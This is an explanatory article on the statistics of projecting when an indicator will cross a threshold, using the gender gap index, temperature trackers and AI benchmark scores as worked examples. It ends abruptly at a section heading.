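# Pitfalls of projecting threshold dates from short-run movements in bounded indicators

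## What does it mean to project a crossing date?

An indicator is a number that an organisation publishes repeatedly to track something no one can observe directly, such as equality between women and men or the ability of an AI model. After some years of readings, people ask when the indicator will reach a threshold, a level that matters to them, such as full parity, 1.5 °C of global warming, or 90% on a test. The usual way to answer is to measure how fast the indicator has been moving and assume it will keep that pace. The date on which it would then reach the threshold is the projected crossing date.

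### Distance divided by slope

The arithmetic is a single division. The forecaster takes the distance still to go and divides it by the slope, which is the estimated change in the indicator per period:

$$\text{time to threshold} = \frac{\text{threshold} - \text{current level}}{\text{slope}}$$

The Global Gender Gap Index is a simple case. It scores how far countries have closed the gaps between women and men in the economy, education, health and politics, with 100% meaning full parity. In the World Economic Forum's *Benchmarking gender gaps, 2025* (2025), the score for the 100 economies present in every edition rises from 64.1% in 2006 to 69.0% in 2025, about 0.25 points a year. At that rate, the remaining 31 points would take 124 years to close. The Forum, presumably working from unrounded figures, puts parity 123 years away. The same method gives no date for health and survival, the component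 closest to parity, because its score has fallen from 96.3% in 2006 to 96.1%.

The window is the stretch of past readings a forecaster uses to estimate the slope. The Forum's window is 19 years. The European Union's climate service, Copernicus, uses 30 years in its public temperature tracker. Burggraaff (2025), in *Assessing global warming with the C3S Global Temperature Trend Monitor*, works through the calculation. A straight line through the monthly readings from January 1995 to January 2025 starts at 0.604 °C above the pre-industrial average and climbs 0.00214 °C a month. It reaches 1.5 °C after (1.5 − 0.604) / 0.00214 = 418.6 months, which is November or December 2029. Equivalently, the line is at about 1.37 °C in January 2025 and takes a little under five years to climb the remaining 0.13 °C or so.

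The current level in that sum is the height of the fitted line. The latest reading may be well above or below the line because of noise, which is variation in the readings that does not reflect change in the thing measured. To someone tracking long-run warming, one unusually hot month is mostly noise. If a forecaster uses the latest reading as the current level, its noise causes error in the projected date.

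The length of the window is a judgement. Carbon Brief's *What record global heat means for breaching the 1.5C warming limit* shows the same temperature record smoothed over the nearest 10, 20 or 30 years and leaves the choice to the analyst. When the pace has recently changed, this choice can determine the projected date almost by itself. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A further fall of 0.05 would take more than two years at the older slope and about four months at the newer one. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the newer slope is a one-off because OpenAI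 had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated progress all at once. If so, the newer slope is a poor guide to the next few years.

The same data can give different crossing dates, depending on how forecasters extend the trend. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) fits several curves to temperatures up to July 2026 and extends each one to 2 °C. The crossing comes around 2036 or 2037 if the acceleration at the end of two of the curves persists, around 2043 if warming follows a line with breaks, and around 2047 on a quadratic curve. The paper calls these dates "conditional illustrations, not forecasts".

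Statisticians define the crossing date more strictly, as the "first hitting time", the first future period in which the indicator reaches the threshold (*Foundation Model Forecasts*, 2025). Because this date is random, a proper forecast gives a probability for each period, plus a probability that the indicator does not cross before the forecast ends. The definition also reveals an ambiguity in everyday claims, because a noisy series can reach a threshold long before its trend does. The Paris Agreement's temperature goals refer to warming measured over 20 years, so one hot year does not count as crossing them (Global Government Forum, *Global warming could breach 1.5°C more than a decade earlier than predicted*). Record-keepers can also disagree about a single year. The year 2024 easily exceeded 1.5 °C in the Copernicus data but reached 1.47 °C in NASA's (Report Earth, *How to think about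 a looming climate threshold*, 2025).

### Counts, shares and composites

The same division means different things for different kinds of indicator. Some are unbounded counts, such as the amount of computation used to train an AI model. A shortage of money or electricity may stop that amount from growing, but its scale has no upper limit. Temperature can be treated the same way here, although it is not a count, because nothing about its scale changes at 1.5 °C.

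A bounded indicator, such as a percentage, has a floor or a ceiling. Most AI benchmark scores are bounded. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* notes that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, while a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. Benchmarks can therefore be used to compare models only in the middle of the range, and models now pass through it quickly.

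The units of a rescaled indicator depend on a conversion, weighting or reference group that its makers chose. The research group Epoch AI built its *Epoch Capabilities Index* to avoid the problems of single benchmarks by combining many of them into one scale. On that scale, Epoch AI found that the best models have advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without the newer step-by-step reasoning. The slope is usable for a projection, but a point has meaning only within the method that produced it, and changing the method can change what a point means.

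An indicator can belong to more than one kind. The gender gap index is both a percentage with a ceiling and a composite of 14 indicators that the Forum chose and combined. The Forum also chose the ceiling. Women are more likely than men to enter higher education in 109 of the 148 economies, and the index counts the female-to-male ratio in each of them as 1.

### A score of 60

In a hypothetical case, a score out of 100 is estimated at 60 and has risen by 1 point a month. The threshold is 90, which is 30 points away, so at that rate the projected crossing is in 30 months.

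A month later the forecaster expects 61, and the reading comes in at 65.

Suppose a score that has been rising 1 point a month jumps from 60 to 65, and the threshold is 90. A forecaster who looks only at the last month takes the slope to be 5 and projects a crossing in 5 months. Another treats the 4 unexpected points as noise, so the true level is 61, the slope is still 1, and the crossing is 29 months away. A third accepts the new level but keeps the old slope, and projects 25 months. All three have done the division correctly. They disagree about whether to estimate the slope from the last month or the whole earlier history, and about how much of the surprise was real. The right size of the update depends on how far the score usually strays from its trend in a single month, which these figures don't include.

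The gender gap index went through a milder version of this. Lewis Silkin's *Global Gender Parity Gap Report 2024* (2024) reports a rise of 0.1 points that year and projected parity in 134 years. In 2025 the score rose by 0.4 points and the World Economic Forum's estimate fell to 123 years. The shorter distance accounts for less than two years of that drop, because the 2024 figures imply a slope of about 0.23 points a year. The rest came from the slope increasing to about 0.25.

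### Why people ask for a date

Some people want a date so they can plan. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American policy institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to decide in advance which observations should make them reconsider. One of their examples is AI systems' share of AI research rising above half. An agency with such a threshold naturally wants to know when it will be crossed. But Sarma and colleagues warn planners against optimising around a single projected date, and recommend preparing for a range of scenarios.

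Others already have a date and want to know whether they will meet it. They divide the remaining distance by the remaining time to get the slope they need. The United Nations has set its Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, and the FAO, its food and agriculture agency, describes a version of this method that compares an indicator's actual growth rate with the required rate. (The FAO's version assumes growth by a constant percentage, which can never reach zero, so it replaces targets of zero with a number slightly above zero.) For the gender gap index in 2025, the required slope was 31 points over five years, or 6.2 points a year, while the actual slope was 0.25 points a year.

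A date also makes a better warning and a better headline than a level does. The World Economic Forum's press release *Gender Gap Closes at Fastest Rate Since Pandemic* (2025) includes "Full Parity Still Over a Century Away" in its title. When Copernicus launched its temperature tracker, van Diemen's *Earth could exceed 1.5°C 'dangerous climate change' threshold by December 2034* (2023) gave the month in its headline. The headline omits the condition stated in the article, that the trend of the past 30 years continues.

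Errors are harder to see in a projected date than in a level, partly because the date comes from dividing the remaining distance to the threshold by the slope. Burggraaff estimates that the pre-industrial baseline for the Copernicus tracker is uncertain by about 0.06 °C, which would hardly show on a chart of global temperature. Dividing by the slope turns this into an uncertainty of two to four years in the date, when the projected crossing is less than five years away. An error in the slope can shift the date even more, because the slope is the divisor.

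The other reason is that people get few chances to check a projected date. A forecast score of 61 for next month can be checked next month, but someone who forecasts a crossing in 30 months can go two years without the threshold itself proving them wrong, and may have replaced the date several times by then. Copernicus's date for 1.5 °C was March 2045 at the time of the Paris Agreement in 2015, according to *World on track to breach 1.5C target by 2030*. It was December 2034 in October 2023 and late 2029 by January 2025, so it became about fifteen years earlier in roughly nine years. Burggraaff treats such shifts as a mixture of real change in the rate of warming and natural variability, and notes that the documentation for Copernicus's tracker presents it as a way to illustrate climate change, not to predict it. The tracker gives a month and year with no margin of error.

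### Crossing the threshold and what it means

When an indicator will cross a threshold and whether the crossing means what people think it means are separate questions, and answering one doesn't help answer the other. Suppose the score of 60 does reach 90 in exactly 30 months, as forecast. An employer who chose 90 because they believed a system with that score could work unsupervised may still be badly wrong.

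*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book on the dangers of advanced AI, grants that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. Its main objection to timelines drawn from charts is that nobody knows which height on the line corresponds to which ability.

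Log-perplexity is a good test of the argument because OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wants to use it as a safety threshold and proposes it as a shared measure for AI developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as models enter the range of 0.68 to 0.7, but admits not knowing what they will be. Pachocki therefore projects a crossing but says almost nothing about what would follow it. Davidmanheim adds that the crossing would mean different things at different companies. Anthropic cuts text into more pieces per word, which lowers its perplexity per piece, so a naive comparison would show its models closer to any fixed limit.

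The indicator can also stay flat while the thing people care about changes. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being nearly three years apart, and infers that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later stages of training. Perplexity does not reflect those stages. Kaplan (2026) makes the same point from Anthropic's side in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but defends perplexity for the narrower purpose of forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. That implies some link between a model's score and its ability, which is more than the If Anyone Builds It page allows, but it falls well short of showing which abilities arrive at 0.69.

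With indicators of social progress, it is easier to overlook what a threshold leaves out, because the meaning of crossing it seems clear from the indicator's name. The gender gap index measures women's outcomes relative to men's, not how good those outcomes are, so a country could reach 100% even if everyone had poor schools and low wages.

Sarma and colleagues describe another way to misread a crossing, which is to confuse the dates when an AI system with some capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when its effects show up in productivity or employment. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date for machines able to outperform people at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour 2116. When American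 factories adopted electricity, productivity rose across the sector two to four decades later. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take as long, since software spreads over the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

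## How uncertain is a date that rests on a few readings?

Suppose a score of 60 has been rising by 1 point a month and the threshold is 90. The projection of 30 months depends on a slope estimated from noisy readings, and the true slope could easily be 0.5 or 1.5. A slope of 1.5 would bring the crossing forward by 10 months, to month 20, while a slope of 0.5, an equally large error, would delay it by 30 months, to month 60.

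The lopsidedness comes from the division. If D is the distance to the threshold and b is the slope, the projected time is T = D/b, and a small error Δb in the slope shifts it by about

$$\Delta T \approx -\frac{D}{b^2}\,\Delta b$$

Because the slope is squared in the denominator, an error in the slope shifts the date more when the trend is slow. An error of 0.1 shifts the date by about three months when the slope is 1, and by about a year when the slope is 0.5. As the slope approaches zero, the date moves further into the future without limit, but even a very steep slope can't put the crossing earlier than today.

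### The error in a fitted slope

How wrong the slope is likely to be depends on the noise and on the number of readings. Suppose the readings scatter around a straight trend with standard deviation σ, and the noise in one month is unrelated to the noise in the next. The variance of a slope fitted by least squares is σ² divided by the sum of the squared distances of the reading times from their midpoint. For n readings one period apart, that sum is n(n²−1)/12, so

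$$\text{Var}(\hat b) = \frac{12\,\sigma^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The variance falls roughly as 1/n³, because extra readings add information and lengthen the window. The table gives the formula's results for the running example, with noise of σ = 2 points, a fitted slope of 1 and 30 points to go.

| Monthly readings | Standard error of slope | 95% interval for slope | Time to crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.06 | 0.88 to 1.12 | 27 to 34 months |
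| 12 | 0.17 | 0.67 to 1.33 | 23 to 45 months |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.06 to 1.94 | 15 months to 40 years |
| 3 | 1.41 | −1.77 to 3.77 | 8 months to no upper end |

A common shortcut is to give the date the same percentage error as the slope. With six readings, this produces 30 ± 28 months, or 2 to 58 months. The lower end is more than a year too early, and the upper end is decades too early.

Taking readings more often helps much less than waiting longer. Four times as many readings in the same six months would only halve the standard error, and only if the noise in neighbouring weeks were independent.

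The table makes several simplifying assumptions, most of which make the date look more certain than it is. One is that the forecaster already knows σ. A forecaster who has to estimate σ from the same readings needs a wider interval, based on Student's t distribution instead of the normal distribution. Twelve readings then give a range of about 22 to 48 months, and six readings no longer give an upper limit.

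The table also treats the current level of 60 as exact, but that level comes from the same fitted line as the slope. A line that is too steep also tends to end too high, so it overstates the pace and understates the remaining distance, and both errors make the projected date too early. With twelve readings, allowing for this widens the interval to about 21 to 47 months.

The last assumption is that the trend is straight. Even a long window doesn't guarantee that the chosen curve is the right one. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recall this example in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, written a month before that date, and note that the population was still finite.

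### When the slope might be zero

In the mid-twentieth century, the statistician E. C. Fieller worked out how to put an interval around a ratio of two uncertain numbers. A projected date is based on such a ratio, the remaining distance to the threshold divided by the slope. If the line reaches the threshold after T months, then the remaining distance minus T times the slope should be zero, apart from estimation error. Under Fieller's method, the forecaster calculates that difference for every T and keeps the dates for which it lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

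When the slope is clearly positive, the dates that Fieller's method does not reject form a finite interval. For six readings, it runs from 14 months to about 43 years away. When the slope's 95% interval includes zero, the dates have no finite upper bound. With three readings, the method allows any crossing date more than about seven months away. It also allows falling lines that crossed 90 in the past and will not return to it, so there may be no future crossing.

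No method that always gives a finite range can ensure that the range contains the true date 95% of the time, because three readings like these can't rule out a flat trend, and a flat trend has no crossing date.

The average waiting time can also be infinite, even when the crossing is certain to happen. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the slope is positive but can't rule out values very close to zero. The chance that the crossing takes longer than t months is the chance that the slope is below 30/t, which shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. That is too slow for the average to be finite. Li and colleagues prove the equivalent result for a model in which AI speeds up its own development. In that model, the expected wait is infinite if the growth exponent might be near its critical value. A forecaster in this position can still give a median, or the probability of a crossing by a given year.

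### Shocks that fade and shocks that stay

So far, we have assumed that noise affects only the reading in which it occurs, so an unusually good month changes neither the next reading nor the underlying trend. In many indicators, however, shocks carry over into later readings. If a country elects a more equal parliament, the seats stay filled that way until the next election, and later changes start from the new level. The simplest model of this kind is a random walk with drift, in which each period adds a fixed amount μ plus a random shock, and every shock is permanent.

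In the continuous version of this model, the time at which the indicator first reaches the threshold has a known distribution, the inverse Gaussian. For a distance D, a drift μ and shocks with standard deviation σ per period, its mean and variance are

$$\text{E}[T] = \frac{D}{\mu}, \qquad \text{Var}(T) = \frac{D\,\sigma^2}{\mu^3}$$

With D = 30, μ = 1 and σ = 2, the mean crossing time is again 30 months, but the standard deviation is 11 months, and 95% of crossings fall between about 14 and 56 months. That spread remains even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. If the indicator instead varied around a fixed trend, knowing the slope and level would be enough to determine when the trend crosses 90.

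Estimating the drift is also harder. The best estimate is the last reading minus the first, divided by the number of periods between them, so the readings in between do not affect it. Its variance is σ²/(n−1), which falls far more slowly than under the cube law above. Twelve monthly readings give a drift of 1 ± 1.2. This interval includes zero, so the date has no upper limit. A forecaster needs 17 readings for the interval to exclude zero, compared with six under the fixed-trend model.

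The model also blurs the line between progress and luck. A random walk with no drift at all will reach the threshold eventually, though the average wait is infinite. One that drifts down by 0.1 points a month still has about a 22% chance of ever reaching 90. (Both figures ignore the ceiling at 100.)

Getting close to the threshold does not make the date precise relative to the time remaining, either. In the example, when only 5 points remain, the mean wait is 5 months and the standard deviation is about 4.5 months. In the self-accelerating model of Li and colleagues, the relative uncertainty about the remaining time stays the same until the end.

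In principle, the readings can show whether an indicator follows a random walk or a fixed trend with noise, because a jump tends to reverse in the next period only around a fixed trend. A dozen readings are rarely enough to tell, and real indicators often mix the two.

### Time to parity

The World Economic Forum has published a projected date for gender parity in every recent edition of its index, so anyone can see how far the date moves. Its *Global Gender Gap Report 2022* (2022) assumes that the average yearly gain of the 102 economies present in every edition since 2006 will continue.

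By 2022, the score had risen by 3.8 points in 16 years, or 0.2375 points a year. The Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2023* (2023) gives a score of 68.6% after a total gain of 4.1 points, which implies a starting score of 64.5% and about 68.3% in 2022. At that rate, the remaining 31.7 points would take 31.7 / 0.2375 ≈ 133 years. The Forum published 132 in 2022, and rounding explains the difference, since a gain of 3.84 points would give 132 and still round to 3.8.

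An average of yearly changes depends only on the first and last scores, because everything in between cancels out. This average suits an index that follows a random walk. If the index instead varies around a steady trend, the average ignores useful information in the middle scores, and with 17 yearly readings its standard error is about 1.8 times that of a fitted line. Either way, the projected date depends heavily on the latest score. An extra 0.1 points in 2022 would have brought projected parity nearly four years closer.

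The table runs from the World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2018* (2018) to the September 2026 edition, whose results come from Gibson's *20 years on and gender gap parity is fracturing* (2026). The gain for 2024 is inferred from the published date.

| Edition | Gain since 2006 (points) | Years to parity | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3.6 | 108 | 2126 |
| 2020 (published December 2019) | about 4 | 99.5 | 2119 |
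| 2021 | 3.6 | 135.6 | 2156 |
| 2022 | 3.8 | 132 | 2154 |
| 2023 | 4.1 | 131 | 2154 |
| 2024 | about 4.2 | 134 | 2158 |
| 2025 | 4.8 | 123 | 2148 |
| 2026 | 5.2 | 120 | 2146 |

The implied year ranged over almost four decades, while the score stayed between about 68% and 69.4%. The year was unchanged only once. The World Economic Forum's *Gender Equality Is Stalling* (2023) notes that a 0.3-point gain left it at 2154.

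A year without progress pushes the date back because the same gain is averaged over more years. The 2018 edition reported almost no change in the score, and its estimate rose from 100 years to 108.

The biggest jump, from 99.5 to 135.6 years, combines this effect with a fall in the score. The Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2020* (2019) describes a gain of about 4 points since 2006. Its estimate is consistent with a gain of 4.1 points over 13 years, and the next edition's with a gain of slightly under 3.6 points over 15 years. The editions came out only 15 months apart, but counting two years is defensible because the data on government ministers dated from January 2019 and January 2021. If the score had not changed, the estimate would have risen to about 115 years. The fall of about half a point added the other 21 years.

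That fall was real in one sense. The World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2021* (2021) traces it mainly to politics, where the score dropped by 2.4 points. Women's share of ministers fell from 23.1% to 9.1% in India and from 23.5% to 17.1% in Indonesia. Because the index weights countries by population, declines in large countries pulled the average down even though the political score rose in 92 economies. The previous edition had credited its earlier parity date to faster progress in politics, especially a strong rise in women ministers. Much of the swing, first towards parity and then away from it, therefore came from changes in the cabinets of a few large countries, which are weak evidence about the next hundred years.

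The World Economic Forum's page for its *Global Gender Gap Report* presents the later date alongside the continuing impact of Covid-19. The pandemic can explain little of the delay, because the 2021 edition used labour-force statistics from 2019 and warned that its results only partly reflected the pandemic.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2025* (2025) explains that its index accepts data up to ten years old. A yearly change in a country's score can therefore include several years of change if the country has just reported new numbers. In the 2021 edition, for example, Lao PDR's score for women in senior jobs rose by more than 53 points because the Forum had replaced a figure from 2010 with one from 2017.

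The set of countries also changes. The World Economic Forum's *10 years of the Global Gender Gap Report* (2015) counted 109 that the index had covered continuously. That count was 106 in 2018, 107 in 2020 and 2021, 102 in 2022 and 2023, 100 in 2025 and 97 in 2026. It should never have risen, as it did between 2018 and 2020, because a country that missed one edition can't later have been in all of them. Dropping a few countries changes the average for every year, past and present. The 2006 score was about 64.5% by the 2023 edition's figures and 64.1% in the 2025 edition. It was 64.2% in the 2026 edition, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Gender Parity Still 120 Years Away* (2026).

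When the total gain is under 5 points, a difference of a few tenths of a point can change the estimate by years. The earlier estimate of 134 years implies a gain of about 4.2 points by 2024, but the 2025 edition's figures imply about 4.4 points by that year. On the newer figures, the 2024 estimate would have been about 128 years. Roughly half of the 11-year drop in the 2025 edition's estimate therefore came from changes to the figures for earlier years, through some mixture of departing countries and updated data. Because the published scores are rounded, the share could be as low as a quarter or as high as three quarters.

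The projected date for the economic part of the index swings widely because the slope is small. It was 118 years away in 2015, 202 in 2018 and 267.6 in 2021, when the average gain was 0.16 points a year. In the next edition it was 151. A falling score, like the one for health, gives no date. By Fieller's reasoning, even a rising score gives a range with no upper limit if the data can't rule out a slope of zero.

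The 2025 edition defends the index as a "stable metric" that uses the 2006 methodology, and the World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) calls it a "consistent measure" of long-term progress. The constant set of countries helps keep the index stable, because it stops new entrants from shifting the average. The Forum has also qualified its dates, writing in 2018 that its regional estimates reflect the pace so far and that policymakers could speed up progress.

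This is a fair defence of the scores, and a long window supports the date better than a short one would. But the countries covered and the age of the data can change even when the formula doesn't, and "the current pace" is uncertain. The index gained 3.6 points in its first 12 years and about 1.6 in the next eight. The remaining gap would close in about 100 years at the earlier pace and about 150 at the later one.

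A rough interval for the 2026 date is wider still. The changes between editions since 2018 have a standard deviation of about 0.33 points. If the index behaves like a random walk with shocks of that size, 20 years of data can only narrow its drift to between about 0.11 and 0.41 points a year. At a constant pace, parity would then be about 75 to 270 years away, before allowing for future shocks.

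## What does a floor or ceiling do to the projection?

A score of 60 that rises by 1 point a month reaches 100 after 40 months. A month later, the same straight line puts it at 101, above the maximum of 100. Any straight line that isn't flat eventually leaves a bounded range. If the score cannot exceed 100, its rise must either slow before month 40 or stop abruptly at 100.

A more precise slope does not solve this problem, because the slope is estimated from the observed window and the bend comes later. The bend may hardly matter for a threshold in the middle of the range, but for one near the ceiling it can determine when the indicator reaches it.

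### Four curves through 23% and 46%

In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its AI agents finish research tasks from its staff without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. When will the agents finish 90% of such tasks?

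The share of tasks the agents finish doubled from 23% to 46% in seven months. If it keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach 90% after 7 × log₂(90/46) ≈ 7 months, in May 2027, and pass 100%, which is impossible, about a month later. If it instead keeps gaining 3.3 points a month, it will reach 90% after 13 months and 100% three months after that.

The log-odds scale avoids impossible values. The odds of success are the number of successes per failure, p/(1−p), where p is the share of tasks that succeed. At 23% the odds are 0.23/0.77 ≈ 0.30, and at 46% they are 0.85. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

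$$L(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The log odds of a share p, L = ln(p/(1−p)), are zero when p is 0.5, fall without limit as p approaches 0, and rise without limit as p approaches 1. A straight line in log odds can therefore continue indefinitely, and converting it back with p = 1/(1+e^(−L)) always gives a share between 0 and 1.

In log-odds, OpenAI's readings are −1.21 and −0.16, a gain of 1.05 in seven months, or about 0.15 a month. A success rate of 90% has log-odds of ln 9 ≈ 2.20, which is 2.36 above the October reading. At 0.15 a month, reaching 90% takes about 16 months from October.

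The log-odds line is one of many curves that stay below the ceiling. A forecaster could also project the failure rate, which fell from 77% to 54% of tasks, a relative drop of about 30%. If it keeps falling by 30% every seven months, the agents will reach 90% success in 33 months.

| Assumption | Months to 80% | Months to 90% | Months to 99% | Rate after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate keeps doubling | 6 | 7 | 8 | 495% |
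| Straight line | 10 | 13 | 16 | 125% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 10 | 16 | 32 | 97% |
| Failure rate keeps falling by 30% | 20 | 33 | 79 | 84% |

The straight-line and log-odds projections match at 80% because the log-odds curve is nearly straight through the middle of the range, but they diverge near the top. The straight line takes less than three months to go from 90% to 99%, while the log-odds curve takes 16 months, and about 15 more to reach 99.9%.

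All four curves pass exactly through both readings, so the readings can't favour one over another. A third reading from the middle of the window would help only if it were very precise. Halfway between March and October, constant doubling gives 32.5%, the log-odds line 33.5%, the straight line 34.5% and the shrinking failure rate 35.5%. Telling neighbouring curves apart would take a standard error of about half a point, which requires a sample of roughly 9,000 tasks. A later reading would separate some of the curves more easily. By April 2027 constant doubling predicts 83% and the shrinking failure rate predicts 60%, but the straight line and the log-odds line will still be only two points apart, at 66% and 68%.

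A forecaster who prefers the log-odds line needs a reason from outside the data. One possible reason is that tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose most tasks are of medium difficulty, a few are very easy and a few very hard, and the agents' ability rises steadily. Their success rate will then rise slowly at first, faster as they reach the medium tasks, and slowly again when only the hardest remain. If the difficulties follow a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve, the success rate will follow an exactly straight line in log-odds. Nobody has shown that research tasks at OpenAI are distributed that way. With a longer tail of very hard tasks, the final rise toward 100% would take longer.

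### What the agents were asked to do

The two readings may not measure the same thing. OpenAI changed its method for the comparison and cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures do not isolate improvement in the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also notes that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise.

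Changes in which tasks researchers delegate could have a large effect, because success varies so much by type of work. OpenAI estimated that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs and 25% of the time when writing code to run and serve models. If researchers delegated only those two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

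Delegation can also hide progress, because people tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust a tool. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* describes researchers delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. If researchers keep raising the difficulty until agents fail fairly often, the success rate could settle well below 90% however capable the agents become.

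According to the same post, OpenAI measured success earlier in the year by having an AI classifier judge whether each task had succeeded, leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Difficulty was an estimate of how long a person would need. If the excluded tasks failed more often than the rest, the published rate was too high. A change in how many tasks the classifier could judge would also move the rate, even if actual success stayed the same.

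The definition of success matters as much. According to the September post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. A count that allowed help would be far higher than one that didn't, and the two would reach 90% at different times.

### Noise near the edges

A success rate measured on a sample of tasks also has sampling error. If n tasks are independent and the true rate is p, the standard error of the measured share is

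$$\text{SE}(p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Sampling error in a percentage is largest at 50% and shrinks towards both ends, so readings near the ceiling look steady. The differences that matter also get smaller there. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, while going from 50% to 51% reduces it by 2%.

The log-odds scale makes this visible. Near a share p, a small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much. Multiplying the standard error by that factor gives

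$$\text{SE}(L) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

which grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. The table shows both errors for a sample of 100 tasks. The last column converts the log-odds error into months of progress at the pace of OpenAI's series, 0.15 a month.

| True rate | Standard error (points) | Standard error (log-odds) | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.20 | 1.3 months |
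| 90% | 3.0 | 0.33 | 2.2 months |
| 95% | 2.2 | 0.46 | 3.1 months |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1.01 | 6.7 months |

On a test of 100 questions, one more correct answer corresponds to about eight days of progress at a score of 50 and nearly five months at a score of 98. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so no line can pass through it. Statisticians often add half a success and half a failure to the count to keep the log-odds finite, but then the position of the last point depends partly on the size of the correction.

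These errors matter when a forecaster converts each reading to log-odds and fits an ordinary line, because that weights every reading equally. A reading of 99% then influences the slope as much as a reading of 50%, although it carries about a twenty-fifth of the information. Logistic regression avoids the problem by working from the counts of successes and failures, which gives each reading the weight n·p(1−p).

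OpenAI's two readings are far from the floor and ceiling, but sampling error could still matter if the samples were small. For a graph in its September post, OpenAI dropped any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. If each reading were based on 50 independent tasks, the 95% interval for the log-odds slope would run from 0.03 to 0.27 a month, so 90% could be anywhere from 9 months to more than 7 years away. With 1,000 tasks each, the range would be 13 to 19 months. The four curves differ far more, from 7 to 33 months, so beyond a certain point larger samples in March and October would have helped a forecaster little in estimating the date.

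### Faulty questions as a hidden ceiling

A percentage can have a ceiling below 100%. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model reads each report and changes the code, and it solves the problem if the new code passes tests the model cannot see. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, investigated whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by the benchmark.

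OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned. Another 26 had tests for features that the description left out, and 7 had other faults.

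If nobody can solve those 82 problems legitimately, the highest honest score is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The problems OpenAI did not audit shouldn't lower this ceiling much, since o3 solved them consistently.

A forecaster who didn't know about the faults might project when the best model would reach 95%. A straight line through the two scores gives 14 months, and a log-odds line gives about 26. With a ceiling of 83.6%, the score would never reach 95%, and the straight line would reach the ceiling in under three months.

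The hidden ceiling also changes the meaning of the slowdown. If the leading models solved none of the faulty problems, their failures on the 418 sound problems would have fallen from about 44 to about 14, which is rapid progress. They would also have already passed 95% on the sound problems, which takes only 397 correct answers, a published score of 79.4%.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them drew on knowledge of the software's release notes. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. This is contamination, meaning that the models had seen some of the questions and answers in training.

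A model can therefore score above the ceiling, but such a score is a bad sign. To get 95%, a model must solve 475 problems, including at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. It might solve a few of these by happening to choose the function name that a test expects, but solving 57 would be strong evidence that it had memorised answers. A forecast of when models will reach 95% on this test would mostly predict when their training data will contain the answers.

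A forecaster who knows the ceiling, c, can build it into the log-odds formula by replacing 1 − p with c − p. Floors need a similar correction. Guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test earns 25%, so the formula should use p − 0.25 in place of p. Both corrections depend on knowing the limit, and estimating an unknown ceiling from the readings is much harder.

A replacement test needs its own audit. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which showed less contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken too. If all the broken tasks rejected correct work, the test's ceiling would be about 70%, but a broken task can also accept incorrect work. Some researchers avoid ceilings by converting success rates into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes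 half the time, but this conversion has its own problems.

### The 2156 Olympics

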